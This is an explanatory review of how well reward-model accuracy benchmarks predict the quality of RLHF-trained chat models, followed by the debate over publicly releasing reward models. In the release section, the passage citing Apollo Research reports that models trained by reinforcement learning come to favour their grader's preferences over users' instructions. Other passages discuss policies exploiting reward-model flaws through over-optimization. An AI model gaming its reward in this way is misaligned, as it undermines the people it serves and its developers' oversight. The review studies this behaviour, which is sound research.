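Of the 17 reward models, the three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers. But PPO with the most accurate of the three raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty.

One of these three reward models was trained only on the Tulu preference data, so its prompts matched those used for PPO. Its policy still scored 56.4, about four points below the plateau. Policies trained with the two reward models that had the right base model but other prompts scored two to three points below the plateau. In this experiment, the wrong base model lowered scores more than the wrong prompts did.

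The mismatched base models, Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both come from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues do not establish why the mismatch matters so much for PPO. In a separate test, they found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model or related models, but they did not test whether this preference causes the drop. Differences in reward variance could also contribute, since reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy.

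The correlation over the whole experiment depends on which reward models it includes:

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO scores |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 |
| All except the worst | 16 | 0.21 |
| Only those that match the policy | 12 | 0.88 |
| Only those scoring at least 49.8 | 14 | −0.72 |

A developer would usually choose among reasonably good reward models, as in the last row. There, choosing by accuracy would have been worse than choosing at random, because the most accurate reward models did not match the policy. Malik and colleagues saw the same pattern with RewardBench, PPE and another benchmark, RM-Bench. They advise developers who use PPO to apply a high-scoring reward model's training method to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

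Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) had reported a similar plateau in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which included a test of a 70-billion-parameter reward model with a 13-billion-parameter policy. According to Malik and colleagues, the earlier study found that reward models with different results on accuracy benchmarks performed similarly well in PPO. The agreement is useful because the earlier study used an older generation of Tulu models, but the two studies are not fully independent because several people worked on both.

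### Four reward models and a test of style

A benchmark may also predict training results poorly because its pairs are too easy. If a strong model writes the better answer and a weak model writes the worse one, a reward model can often choose correctly by recognizing the strong model's style. To avoid this, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same language model for both answers in most pairs, and the wrong answer differs from the right one in small but important ways. In one example, the wrong answer confuses quantum superposition with quantum entanglement when explaining Schrödinger's cat.

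Each answer appears in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Easy accuracy covers the three in which the right answer is longer or has more formatting, normal accuracy covers the three in which the styles match, and hard accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average in the original test, but its accuracy was 89.0% on easy comparisons and only 46.6% on hard ones.

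To test whether hard accuracy predicts training results, Liu and colleagues used four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset. The corresponding policies all started from Tulu 2 13B and were trained with PPO under the same settings. Reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat questions tended to produce policies whose scores on a chat benchmark depended less on style.

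Liu and colleagues then compared RM-Bench accuracy with the policies' results in mathematics, coding and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. They call the first correlation strong in their summary but moderate in their analysis, and "moderate" is the fairer description.

The p-values are consistent with a calculation that used 12 points, one for each of the four reward models in each of the three subjects. If those points were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.55 would run from −0.03 to 0.85. But a reward model's results may be related across subjects, and with only four independent points the interval would run from −0.87 to 0.99.

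Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for coding. They argue that code usually has a consistent style, which is plausible, but choosing a measure separately for each subject makes a high correlation more likely to arise by chance. The four reward models also had similar and fairly low accuracies, averaging between 52% and 60% on RM-Bench, where guessing gives 50%.

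### Six reward models and personal preferences

In all the benchmarks so far, one answer is supposed to be better for everyone, or at least for most people. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify the answer that suits a particular user. For each of 2,830 questions, a language model wrote one answer that met the user's stated needs and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. But on a five-point scale for meeting the user's needs, the answers written to meet them averaged about 4.9 and the others about 1.5.

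The reward models received only the question and the answers, without the user's history. The most accurate, Gemini-3-Flash, was right in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. Adding the raw history made reward models less accurate, probably because they had not been trained on such input.

Ma and colleagues tested the benchmark by using six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. A larger Qwen model judged whether the policy's answers met each user's needs.

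| Benchmark | Spearman correlation, best-of-16 | Spearman correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| PRISM-Personalized | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The correlations are too weak and uncertain to support Ma and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy on their benchmark is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy. Ranking six reward models at random would give a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. Swapping two neighbouring models in one ranking can change the correlation by as much as 0.29, which is more than the difference in correlation between the new benchmark and either of the others in best-of-16 sampling.

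They defend the rankings by pointing out that each accuracy rests on about 1,000 pairs per subject and has a margin of error of only about three percentage points. More test pairs make each accuracy more precise, but the comparison still includes only six reward models. Even the order of those six is partly uncertain, because several of their accuracies differ by less than the margin of error.

The comparison also favours the new benchmark, because the judge evaluates the policies on the same questions and user needs that define the benchmark's preference pairs. The judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of those pairs, but each pair was built so that one answer met the user's needs and the other did not. This agreement is weak evidence that the judge can detect smaller differences between the answers of two similar policies.

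### Why the results differ

The intervals below use the formula given earlier. They are approximate for Spearman correlations and assume that the points in each experiment are independent.

| Study | Reward models | Policy | Method | Judge | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
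| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Malik and colleagues, all | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | PPO | Nine benchmarks | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| Malik and colleagues, plateau only | 9 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | PPO | Nine benchmarks | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
| Ivison and colleagues | Up to 70 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters | PPO | Benchmarks | Similar results despite different accuracy | – |
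| Liu and colleagues | 4, giving 12 points | Tulu 2 13B | PPO | Mathematics, coding and safety benchmarks | 0.55 | −0.03 to 0.85 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Best-of-16 | Language model with user's needs | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | PPO | Language model with user's needs | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

Most of these intervals overlap, so chance alone could explain many of the differences. The clearest exception is in Malik and colleagues' work, where the interval for best-of-16 is entirely above the one for the PPO plateau.

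The range of accuracies explains part of that gap. Suppose accuracy and quality have a correlation of r over a wide range of reward models. If a developer compares only models whose accuracies have u times the original spread, the correlation becomes

r · u / √(1 − r² + r² · u²)

provided that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 if the spread is halved and to 0.32 if it is cut to a quarter. Deliberately bad reward models, such as those trained on flipped labels by Malik and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, therefore raise the correlation.

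A narrow range of scores cannot fully explain the plateau, because the nine reward models on the PPO plateau still differed by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2. The training method also matters. Best-of-n sampling and DPO, as Frick and colleagues used it, depend only on how the reward model ranks a fixed set of answers, whereas PPO also depends on the size of the score gaps and on errors on new kinds of answers. Frick and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for PPO.

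Accuracy also predicts chat-model quality better when the test resembles the task. In PPE, the human preference pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. Malik and colleagues tested reward models on general prompts, and their PPO results were worse when a reward model's training prompts or base model did not match the policy's. A developer training a chat model for medical or legal questions would have more reason to rely on a test made from the product's own prompts than on either benchmark.

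Finally, the studies judged quality differently. Arena voters respond to style as well as correctness, while many of the benchmark tasks used by Malik and colleagues have answers that a program can check. Training with a reward model might make a policy's answers clearer without helping it solve more mathematics problems, and voters could notice that improvement even if the benchmark scores stayed on the plateau. None of these studies had human voters judge the 17 PPO-trained policies, so we don't know whether people would have seen a difference.

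## Measures that predict training results better than plain accuracy

Plain accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, and benchmarks usually compute it on answers that the policy might never write. In 2026 several research groups proposed measures that account for other factors, such as which answers the policy is likely to write or whether a reward model gives sound reasons for its choices. Another group tried to predict the trained policy itself. These methods take more work than computing a benchmark score, and most of the evidence for them comes from a few reward models.

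### Why some errors speed up training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* sorts a reward model's errors by their effect on training and claims that some of them help. Suppose a policy can write five answers to a prompt: one excellent, one mediocre and three bad. The updates below use the earlier formula for a simplified policy, probability × (reward − average reward).

| Answer | Starting probability | Gold reward | Update with the gold reward | Update if the mediocre answer scores −1 |
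|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad answer | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the gold reward, the mediocre answer's update is eight times as large as the best answer's, mainly because the policy generates the mediocre answer ten times as often. The best answer therefore becomes rarer at first, and progress then nearly stops. Once the policy generates the mediocre answer 98% of the time and the best one 2% of the time, the best answer's update is only 0.004.

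If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer as low as the bad ones, or slightly lower, the best answer gains probability from the start. A reward model that scored it slightly lower would misrank three of the seven pairs in which one answer is truly better, so it would be only 57% accurate, yet it would train this policy faster than a perfectly accurate one.

Razin and colleagues simulated training with these numbers and saw both patterns. They also proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. Training on the gold reward takes time at least proportional to p^(−14/13), where p is the best answer's starting probability. With the mediocre answer marked down, training takes time at most proportional to 1/p. The two bounds diverge slowly, since making the best answer 1,000 times rarer multiplies the first by about 1,700 and the second by 1,000.

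Reward variance at the start of training would give the wrong prediction here, since it is 0.82 for the gold reward and 0.19 for the altered one. The gold reward's variance collapses later, when the policy almost always writes the mediocre answer.

The proof treats the answers as unrelated, but a language model that learns to write a mediocre explanation may also become more likely to write an excellent one. The paper shows that when the two answers are similar enough, the policy may need the reward model to give the mediocre answer a decent score to reach the best one.

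The researchers trained a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once, for example to start its answer with a verb and to meet a further condition. When one instruction was much easier and the model earned half a point for each, it could still learn only the easier one. When only answers that followed both instructions earned a reward, the model learned both in about half of the main experiment's runs and neither in the rest.

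The harmful errors are high scores for bad answers, which can cause over-optimization, and middling scores for bad answers that the policy often writes, which can stall training. Unless the answer is the best one, a wrong score below the policy's average is usually harmless, because the answer would not gain probability anyway. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never writes also has little effect. But the proof requires the answer to be exponentially rarer as training gets longer, so it doesn't rule out damage from rare errors in a long run.

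### Accuracy that ignores harmless errors

The same paper turns part of this theory into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. It counts a pair as correct if

r(worse) < max( r(better), average score of the policy's own answers )

Suppose the reward model gives the better answer 0.3 and the worse one 0.6, while the policy's own answers to the prompt average 1.2. Plain accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because the worse answer scores below the policy's average and training is unlikely to make it more common. If the average were 0.5, both measures would count an error.

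This rule can also hide serious faults. A reward model that scored every test answer below the policy's average would be 100% accurate by this measure, even if some answers were excellent. Harm-aware accuracy is therefore safer to use alongside plain accuracy than in place of it.

The researchers tested the measure on four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters: two Llama models, an OLMo model and a Qwen model. They trained each policy three times with each of 13 reward models, for a total of 156 runs. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 ranged from 30.6 to 84.1. ArmoRM supplied the gold reward.

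Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than plain accuracy. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also tended to lose less of the possible gain. But no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.19 to 0.78. Giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write brought no consistent improvement.

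The choice of prompts had a clearer effect. These results use 500 of the prompts on which the policies trained. The negative correlation for RewardBench 2 appeared even though the researchers had replaced the benchmark's labels with ArmoRM's preferences, so a conflict between the original labels and the gold reward cannot explain it. More likely, a reward model's agreement with ArmoRM on one set of prompts and answers was a poor predictor of its agreement on another.

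Harm-aware accuracy takes little compute to measure once a developer has a policy. The researchers sampled ten answers per prompt to estimate each average, and every reward model could score the same 5,000 answers. They acknowledge that the measure still misses much of what makes a reward model effective, partly because rankings don't reflect how large the gaps in quality are.

### Whether the stated reasons are sound

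A generative reward model can choose the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer offers sympathy and practical advice in a bulleted list, while the other describes anxiety clinically. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because its bullet points are easy to scan. A policy trained on such judgments might learn to write more lists instead of kinder answers.

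*R-Align*'s combined score counts a verdict only if both the choice and the reasons are right:

combined score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons)

Gemini-3-Pro, a Google language model, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether each reward model's explanation named the same decisive factors. For HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written comments, it combined three reviewers' comments into one explanation. For RewardBench 2 and the human preference pairs in PPE, it was given only the label and had to infer a justification.

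The researchers used PPO to train Qwen3-8B with several reward models, some trained on verdicts alone and others on verdicts and reasons. The first three columns of figures below are for HelpSteer3, and the last is the policy's average on eight benchmarks, which was 53.9 before PPO training.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons | Combined score | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
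| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% | Collapsed during training |

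Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy but made the reasons it gave worse. RRM-32B was about as accurate as the original Qwen3-14B on all three test sets, yet the policy trained with it deteriorated even as the policy's reward kept rising.

On HelpSteer3, the correlation with the policies' results was 0.366 for plain accuracy and 0.947 for the combined score. The gap was similar on the other two test sets. These correlations appear to use only the seven reward models in the table, so the 95% intervals would be about −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy and 0.68 to 0.99 for the combined score.

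Most of the gap comes from RRM-32B. Among the other six reward models, the correlations calculated from the table are 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.90 for the combined score. The experiment shows that checking the reasons can reveal a dangerous reward model that accuracy misses, but it is much weaker evidence for using the combined score to rank ordinary reward models.

The judge, Gemini-3-Pro, is another weakness. It has by far the lowest rate of unsound reasons in the paper, 5.6% on HelpSteer3, but its reasons were compared with reference reasons it had written itself. The researchers checked its judgements against human ones in 53 cases, all verdicts by Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3. The two agreed well, with an F1 score of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). However, the human annotators also worked from Gemini's reference reasons, so this check did not test whether those reasons were right.

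A reward model's explanation may differ from what determined its verdict. In this experiment, PPO used only the verdict, so unsound reasons could affect the policy only if they reflected a fault in how the reward model chose. The measure also needs reference reasons for every pair, and it cannot assess an ordinary reward model that returns only a score.

### Whether confidence matches accuracy

A reward model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, among answers it gives a 70% chance of being the best, about 70% should be the best. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group predictions by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

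For example, suppose a reward model is given 100 prompts. On 60 of them its confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 80%, and on the other 40 its confidence is 60% and its accuracy is 65%. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured this error for reward models on RewardBench 2. They converted the scores of each prompt's four answers into probabilities with an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula:

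P(answer i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))

Well-calibrated reward models tended to be accurate, but the relationship was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for whether an answer addressed the question, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because safety is more a matter of degree, whereas one small mistake can make a mathematical solution wrong.

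They leave the effect on RLHF to future work, but calibration error alone probably predicts little about it. If four answers score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the best has a predicted probability of 61%. Doubling every score raises this to 85%, but best-of-n sampling would still select the same answer, and training that divides rewards by their standard deviation would not change. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, calibration error was one of the worst predictors of policy quality.

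### Checking the reward on the policy's changing answers

A reward model that is accurate before training may become less reliable as the policy changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* using mathematics problems, where a program could check every answer the policy wrote. They trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps with a form of GRPO. At each step it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of 25,600 answers per run.

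Researchers at FuturixAI compared two reward models that started from the same 27-billion-parameter language model. One used the language model's ordinary next-word probabilities to judge whether an answer was correct. The other, FuturixAI's own, had an extra output layer trained to make decisions. Neither had access to the reference solutions. The researchers calibrated both on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models and then left them unchanged.

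| Reward | Calibration error on the policy's answers | Accuracy on MATH500 after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Next-word probabilities | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's reward model | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Reference solutions | – | 76.9% |

The random reward is a useful control because some Qwen models improve at mathematics even when their rewards are meaningless. The random reward had almost no effect here, so the larger gains came from the informative rewards. FuturixAI's reward model had about half the calibration error of the other, and the policy trained with it led by 1.3 points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.1). Because that interval includes zero, the experiment doesn't show that better calibration leads to a better policy.

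One reason is that 57% of the groups of eight answers were all right or all wrong. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so these groups gave the policy almost nothing useful to learn, whichever reward model scored them. If a policy solves a problem with probability p each time, the chance of such a group is

p^8 + (1 − p)^8

This is less than 1% when p is 0.5 but 43% when p is 0.9. A developer could therefore spend a lot on a better reward model and see little benefit because the training prompts are too easy or too hard.

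The reward model's calibration also depended on problem difficulty. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy on the 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. The reward model gave answers to these problems an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The policy improved less than one trained with the reference solutions, although the difference was within the margin of error. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating the reward model on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems.

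The researchers trained policies only on mathematics, with one run per reward, and used their own company's reward model. They also checked the model's calibration on stored answers in other fields, and it was worst for programming. Applying the method to a chatbot would be harder because people would have to judge a fresh sample of answers at each stage. But even a small sample could reveal a problem that a fixed benchmark cannot, such as a reward that keeps rising while people stop preferring the new answers.

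### Predicting a policy without training it

A developer who has already trained several policies may be able to preview the result of using a new reward model. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, start from the formula behind DPO, in which the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β). If the new reward is a weighted sum of old rewards with weights α_1, α_2 and so on, its optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

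π_start · (π_1/π_start)^(α_1) · (π_2/π_start)^(α_2) · …

where π_1, π_2 and so on are the policies trained on the old rewards. Suppose an answer has a starting probability of 1%, and two earlier policies raised it to 2% and 4%. With weights of one half each, the formula gives 1% × √2 × √4 = 2.8%, before adjusting all the probabilities to add up to one.

The weights come from a linear regression. The new reward model scores a small set of answers, and the regression predicts those scores from how much each earlier policy raised or lowered each answer's probability. The preview then generates text by combining the earlier policies' next-word probabilities using these weights. This is approximate because the exact formula applies to whole answers.

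A new reward is rarely an exact mixture of old ones, so Hamidieh and colleagues also compute a coverage score, which measures how well the regression predicts the new reward model's scores on held-out answers. They tested the score by predicting each of 50 policies from others trained on different rewards. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the gain in reward and was no closer to the real policy than the starting policy was. Three of the 23 predictions with good coverage failed, compared with 15 of the other 27.

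The test most relevant to choosing a reward model used five policies trained with smaller reward models to preview the result of training with a larger one from the same family, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The preview matched the real policy's gain in reward and was closer to it than a second training run with the same reward model. When the preview instead used policies trained on nine reward models from other developers, it recovered less of the gain.

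These results concern the new reward model's own score, not human judgements of quality. A preview could match that score and still not reveal that people dislike the trained policy's answers. Hamidieh and colleagues caution that the preview may miss rare exploits absent from the scored answers, and they have not tested whether it predicts other unintended effects. Most of their policies had only 0.6 billion parameters.

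The method is therefore most useful to a developer who already has a collection of policies trained from the same starting model. Anyone else would have to train those policies first, which would cost more than testing a few reward models directly.

### How to choose a reward model today

The studies so far support testing reward models in stages, with each stage leaving fewer models for the next, more demanding test. None of them has tested the whole sequence.

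1. Use public benchmarks to rule out poor reward models, but not to choose among good ones. Check each model's weakest category as well as its average. For PPO, prefer a reward model built from the same base model as the policy.

2. Build a test from the prompts that training will use. Have the current policy write several answers to each prompt, and ask people to rank them. Calculate plain and harm-aware accuracy, and check whether the scores differ enough within each prompt to give the policy something to learn. With 500 independent pairs and an accuracy of about 70%, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so smaller differences should not decide the choice.

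3. If a reward model explains its verdicts, read the explanations for a sample of pairs it judged correctly. Reject a model that often relies on length or formatting when the real difference is a factual error. This check does not need Gemini's reference reasons if the readers know the subject.

4. Use the remaining reward models for best-of-16 sampling, and have people compare the selected answers with ordinary answers from the policy. This shows whether high scores go to answers that people like. It cannot show how the policy will behave after PPO. If suitable earlier policies exist, a PoEM preview with good coverage can add some evidence about that.

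5. Train the policy briefly with the best two or three reward models, keeping the prompts and settings the same. Save several checkpoints and have people compare their answers without knowing which reward model produced them. If voters prefer one policy 56% of the time, about 550 votes would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Also track answer length, and repeat the accuracy test on the new answers.

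The trial must be long enough to show more than which reward model improves the policy fastest. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment on hard problems, the policy trained without reference solutions made no real progress in the first 25 steps and all of its gain in the next 25. A reward model that gives quick early gains can also cause over-optimization later. If the leading policies are still improving or have only just begun to get worse, the developer should extend their runs before choosing. When the results are close, a second run with a different random seed is worthwhile, because Agnihotri and Kapoor found that just re-evaluating the same checkpoint changed its score by almost a point.

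## The argument for releasing strong reward models, and the objections

A developer can run all of these tests because it has the reward model. Outsiders usually have only the finished chat model. Since early 2023, a few writers have argued that outsiders should have the reward model too.

### How the case developed

In January 2023, about a month after ChatGPT appeared, elandgre, a user of the online forum LessWrong, published *On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*. Much of the post is about the "alignment tax", the weaker performance, extra work and delay that come with making a language model behave as people want. If one company released a good reward model, others could train with it instead of building their own. The post also argues that many people should study how reward models fail while the stakes are still low, and that the public should be able to see which values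 they contain.

Nathan Lambert made a more modest request that April in Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*. He asked OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company to let researchers score texts with a reward model through an API, an online interface that would return the scores without giving them the model. In July, Meta released the Llama 2 chat models, but apparently not the reward models used to train them. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Llama 2* that Meta's claim about accuracy made him even more annoyed that nobody was "open-sourcing a strong reward model".

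In October 2023, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick called for "open or partially-open releases" in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. By early 2024, Lambert's list of public reward models had only about ten that people could run, none from a top laboratory. He argued in *Why reward models are key for alignment* (Interconnects) that reward models are useful for auditing language models as well as training them.

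The combined case has four premises:

1. Training passes what the reward model has learned into the chat model.
2. Anyone with access can test a reward model directly and cheaply by scoring pairs of texts.
3. Outsiders find faults that developers miss.
4. Release costs the developer little.

### Does a fault in the reward model reach the chat model?

The result of reinforcement learning depends on what the policy wrote before training as well as on the reward model, so Lambert's claim in Interconnects that reinforcement learning is known to extract all the information from the reward model is too strong. Under the KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by e^(score gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. For a reward model that scores a politically slanted answer 0.2 points above a neutral one, the table shows how often the optimal policy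 would choose the slanted answer when it writes one of the two.

| Slanted answer's share before training | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The same fault could dominate one chat model's answers and barely appear in another's. The formula is only a rough guide, because real training stops short of the optimum and what a policy learns on one prompt can affect its answers to others.

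Some recent evidence supports the premise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on graders, a broader term than reward models for whatever assigns the reward. The work showed that as reinforcement learning proceeds, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. When this happens, a developer's written policy is a poor guide to what its model has learned, and the grader may be a better one.

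Inferring the reward model's behavior from the chat model's is less reliable than the reverse. Lambert pointed to research on ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice and thought it likely that the reward model was inconsistent too. But the inconsistency could also have come from the base model, which was trained on large amounts of contradictory text. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick suggest comparing the biases of the base model, the reward model and the trained chat model. If the base model has a bias that the reward model neither rewards nor penalizes, the reward model is probably not the cause of that bias in the chat model.

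### What scoring pairs of texts can show

To test a reward model for a bias, a researcher writes two answers to the same prompt that differ in one feature, such as the nationality of a person they mention. The prompt must be the same because scores for different prompts are not comparable. The model scores both answers, and the difference between the scores measures its preference. Repeating this over many prompts averages out the effects of incidental wording.

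Lambert's essay in Interconnects lists the advantages of studying a reward model over questioning a chat model. A reward model needs no special prompting and gives its result in one step, without having to generate an explanation. It can also score text that the chat model rarely writes. If a chat model gives a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts, a researcher would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This advantage is smaller if the chat model's weights are public, because a researcher can calculate the probability of a given text directly.

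Lambert, Gilbert and Zick propose two further tests. One compares the scores of potentially harmful texts with those of neutral ones. The other searches for strings with unexpectedly high or low scores, which a policy might learn to exploit.

Getting scores is much easier than interpreting them. Lambert used a public reward model to score a sentence as it grew one word at a time. "I love to walk" scored −0.39 and "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.31. Adding a comma lowered the score to 1.62, and then adding "what" lowered it to −0.20. He could not see why the scores changed this way. Reward models learn from complete answers, though, so erratic scores on fragments may have little effect on training. Lambert notes that developers who use PPO commonly give truncated answers less weight because the rewards for those answers vary so widely. An outsider who found the same pattern in a closed company's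 reward model would not know whether the company had already dealt with it.

### Why outsiders might find more

Outsiders already test closed chat models, and Lambert, Gilbert and Zick point out that researchers can discover attacks on these models without the company's help. Outsiders cannot test a private reward model this way. The company may also reuse it to train the next chat model, so a fault in the reward model can outlast the chat model in which it first appeared.

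Publishing an accuracy figure would not solve this. The same authors warn that agreement with held-out data is unlikely to reveal conflicts between annotators. Suppose one reward model is 86% accurate for every group of annotators, and another is 90% accurate for a group that supplied nine-tenths of the labels but 50% accurate, no better than chance, for everyone else. Both are 86% accurate overall, but only the first is useful to the minority.

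The meaning of an accuracy figure also depends on what the labels measure. Lambert expected companies to start rewarding chatbots for users' behaviour, such as whether people close the tab, pause for a long time or click to regenerate an answer. He compared this to the way TikTok chooses videos. A reward model could predict such behaviour very accurately and still favour answers that users would not endorse on reflection. Unlike an accuracy figure, the training data would show what the company had chosen to reward.

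Public reward models provide some evidence that outside tests can find serious weaknesses. For example, Liu and colleagues showed that length and formatting could easily mislead one of the best public models. We don't know whether companies with closed reward models have already found and corrected such faults.

### Does the case depend on Meta's claim about accuracy?

Lambert's complaint in July 2023 followed from Meta's claim. If the reward model largely determines how good the chat model is, the reward model seems the obvious place to look for faults. But a very strong link between accuracy and quality would also weaken the case for release, because a developer could publish the reward model's accuracy and outsiders could use it to estimate the chat model's overall quality without seeing the reward model.

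The experiments found a less reliable link between reward-model accuracy and chat-model quality, especially for PPO. Published accuracy is therefore less informative, which gives outsiders more reason to want access to the reward models. But it is also less certain that what they find will matter. If even a large difference in accuracy may not change the chat model's quality, a single fault might have no effect either.

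A reward model's accuracy is an average over many kinds of answers, but a fault usually affects only one kind. A chat model can therefore learn a fault from the reward model, such as a preference for long answers, even when overall accuracy is a poor predictor of the chat model's quality.

The case for release does not depend on Meta's claim, but an auditor must show that each fault affected the chat model. This requires the reward model and copies of the policy from before and after training. The auditor measures the score gap on paired texts, checks that the original policy sometimes writes the higher-scoring kind of answer, and then checks whether such answers became more common. Training a second policy after correcting the fault would give stronger evidence. If a company releases only the reward model, outsiders can find a fault but cannot show that it affected the company's chatbot.

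### What release would cost the developer

Companies keep reward models private mainly because they fear losing a competitive advantage, according to elandgre, who thinks the fear is misplaced. Few companies have the computing power and experience to train the largest language models, so a company that released its reward model could still compete on scale, private data and business partnerships.

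The post adds that openness could produce a better reward model than any company could alone. Ordinary annotators cannot judge Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and ChatGPT may have miscounted the syllables in haiku because few poets had checked its answers. Experts might contribute their judgements to a public project, as programmers contribute to PyTorch, a widely used software library that Meta made public. However, there is often no way to test a preference as programmers test a change to software, and some contributors might want to bias the result.

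Lambert thought reward models carried less risk to intellectual property than base models did, since people were already using the outputs of GPT-4 and Claude to train other models. He guessed that no company had opened a reward-model API because companies expected nobody to use it or feared that competitors would use it to reproduce their chat models.

That fear is reasonable. In a post he later corrected, Lambert gave estimates of what Meta spent on preference data for Llama 2, ranging from over $8 million to about $25 million. A competitor with the resulting reward model could label its own training pairs without hiring annotators, as Frick and colleagues did. But PPO can produce a poor policy when the reward model comes from a different base model, so a shared reward model would save competitors some of the cost but not all of it, as elandgre expected.

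Releasing the weights creates a bigger problem, because most of a reward model is the language model it was built from. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick note that such a reward model can still generate text. A company that keeps its chat model closed could reveal most of that model by releasing its reward model. Meta's reward models would have revealed little more about the underlying language model, because Meta had already published Llama 2-Chat.

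Lambert asked for an API, which avoids this problem. The company could instead train a separate reward model from a public language model and release it, but outsiders would then be studying a reward model that was not used to train the company's chatbot.

The companies treat the commercial risk of disclosure as significant. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes earlier efforts by Anthropic and OpenAI to control what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets.

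### Gaming, over-optimization and misuse

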